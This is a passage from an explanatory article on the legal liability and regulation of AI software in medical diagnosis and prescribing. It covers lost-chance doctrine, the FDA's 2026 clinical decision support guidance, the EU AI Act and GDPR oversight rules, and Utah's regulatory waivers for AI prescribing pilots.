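A patient whose case waits nine weeks for review may have no claim against the software's manufacturer or any individual radiologist. The software correctly deferred the case, and the radiologist may have reviewed it carefully when it reached her. The hospital would be the main defendant, for deferring more cases than it could review and doing nothing about the queue. Its records would include when the software deferred the case and how long other cases were waiting.

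Proving that the delay did harm is the hardest part. Many breast cancers change little in nine weeks. American courts traditionally require the patient to show that earlier diagnosis would more likely than not have prevented the injury, though some states allow compensation for a lost chance. In *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), a delayed diagnosis of lung cancer had cut a man's chance of surviving five years from 39% to 25%. Washington's Supreme Court let the case proceed even though he would probably have died either way.

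German courts don't generally compensate patients for a lost chance. But if the treatment error was gross, the burden of proof shifts to the clinician or hospital, who must show that the error did not cause the injury. A hospital that knowingly let urgent cases wait for months would be at greater risk of a finding of gross error than one with a brief backlog.

### What American law requires

Anyone deciding whether a biopsy system needs a clinician might expect the FDA to have settled the question. Its January 2026 guidance answers a different one, namely which decision-support programs are medical devices. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January to replace a version from 6 January, explains that a program escapes device regulation only if it meets four conditions:

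- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from medical equipment.
- It works with medical information, such as a doctor's report or a single laboratory result.
- It supports a health professional's judgement and does not replace or direct it.
- It lets the professional check the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software.

Software that estimates the risk of cancer from a mammogram fails the first condition, so it is a device even if a radiologist reviews every result. A program that booked biopsies would also fail the third condition, because it would replace the clinician's judgement about whether to do one.

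The regulatory status of software that starts from a radiologist's written report is less obvious. The FDA counts a report that "a BIRADS category 4 lesion is present" as medical information, so a program that uses it may avoid device regulation if it meets the other conditions. In one of the agency's examples, a program that uses mammography reports to suggest follow-up options is still a device because it doesn't adequately disclose what information it used or which variables influenced its suggestions.

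The FDA's 2026 guidance also relaxes enforcement for programs that give a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA has not changed its reading of the statute and doesn't say how developers should judge when only one option is appropriate. A borderline decision about whether to biopsy seems a poor fit for this exception, because a biopsy, a further test and a repeat scan can all be reasonable.

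The guidance is not binding, and it doesn't require a clinician to review each case. Whether a device may work alone depends on the use the FDA authorised it for, and other rules can still require a person to be involved. Federal mammography regulations, for example, require every report to name the physician who interpreted the images. An American clinic therefore could not let software close mammogram cases that no physician had read, however low the risk.

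### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system. Most diagnostic software will count as high-risk, because EU medical device law already requires an outside body to assess it.

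Article 14 requires human oversight suited to the system's risks, autonomy and context, but it does not generally require anyone to review each decision before it takes effect. It is therefore debatable what oversight a biopsy system would need. For certain uses of remote biometric identification, the article forbids any action on a match until at least two people have verified it, but it has no similar rule for invasive procedures.

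These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law has moved the start dates for high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, including medical devices. Once the duties apply, a breach could also help an injured patient's claim, because the revised Product Liability Directive presumes a defect when a product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm.

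Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is already in force and may be a bigger obstacle to automatic action. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. European data protection authorities list decisions that affect access to health services as examples of decisions with such effects. Closing a case without review could well qualify. Booking a biopsy could too, but this is less certain because the patient can decline.

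The exceptions to Article 22 are narrow for health data. The hospital needs suitable safeguards and either the patient's explicit consent or a law that allows the processing for reasons of substantial public interest. A screening programme could ask each woman for consent, but it would have to offer a human reading to those who refused. Article 22 makes no exception for clear cases, so it could restrict software that closes only very low-risk mammograms as well as software that acts on borderline predictions.

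A signature may not be enough to avoid Article 22. The same authorities say that human involvement must be meaningful and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. Lawyers may apply the same reasoning to a risk score that radiologists almost always follow, but it is unclear whether courts would accept the comparison.

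### The legal basis of Utah's waivers

Utah's prescribing pilots operate under state law. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) signed the first 12-month agreement with Doctronic and the state's Division of Professional Licensing. The statute allowed the office to grant temporary "regulatory mitigation" with the consent of the relevant agencies, according to Counsel Stack's *Regulatory mitigation agreements* (2026). A company could request one 12-month extension.

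The scope of that power was open to argument. FindLaw's *Definitions* gives the earlier wording, under which mitigation covered restitution to users, time to correct violations before penalties, reduced fines and "other terms tailored to identified issues". This reads more like a promise of lenient enforcement than permission to do what only a licensed prescriber may do. For that permission, Doctronic would have to rely mainly on the last phrase. The law firm Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* calls the pilot a significant departure from traditional state controls on medical practice.

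Utah's legislature has since made the power explicit. *H.B. 320* rewrote the definitions, and the Utah Code now describes an agreement that lets a company use AI "despite a law or rule that might impede or interfere with that use". The state replaced the earlier version of the programme in May 2026, four months after it signed Doctronic's agreement and five months before Nolla began prescribing, so Nolla's pilot appears to have a firmer legal basis than Doctronic's.

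The change came too late to prevent a dispute. In its April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement late. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) wrote to the state in May to support the board's call for a suspension.

A Utah agreement can relax state rules, but it cannot waive federal ones, including the FDA's requirements for medical devices. It also does not appear to protect a company from lawsuits by its patients. FindLaw's *Regulatory mitigation agreements* records the earlier text, under which a company that broke the law or the terms of its agreement could lose its place in the programme and face civil and criminal penalties. The state also disclaimed responsibility for any losses from a company's participation. A patient harmed by a wrong prescription would still have to sue the company and prove negligence or a defect.
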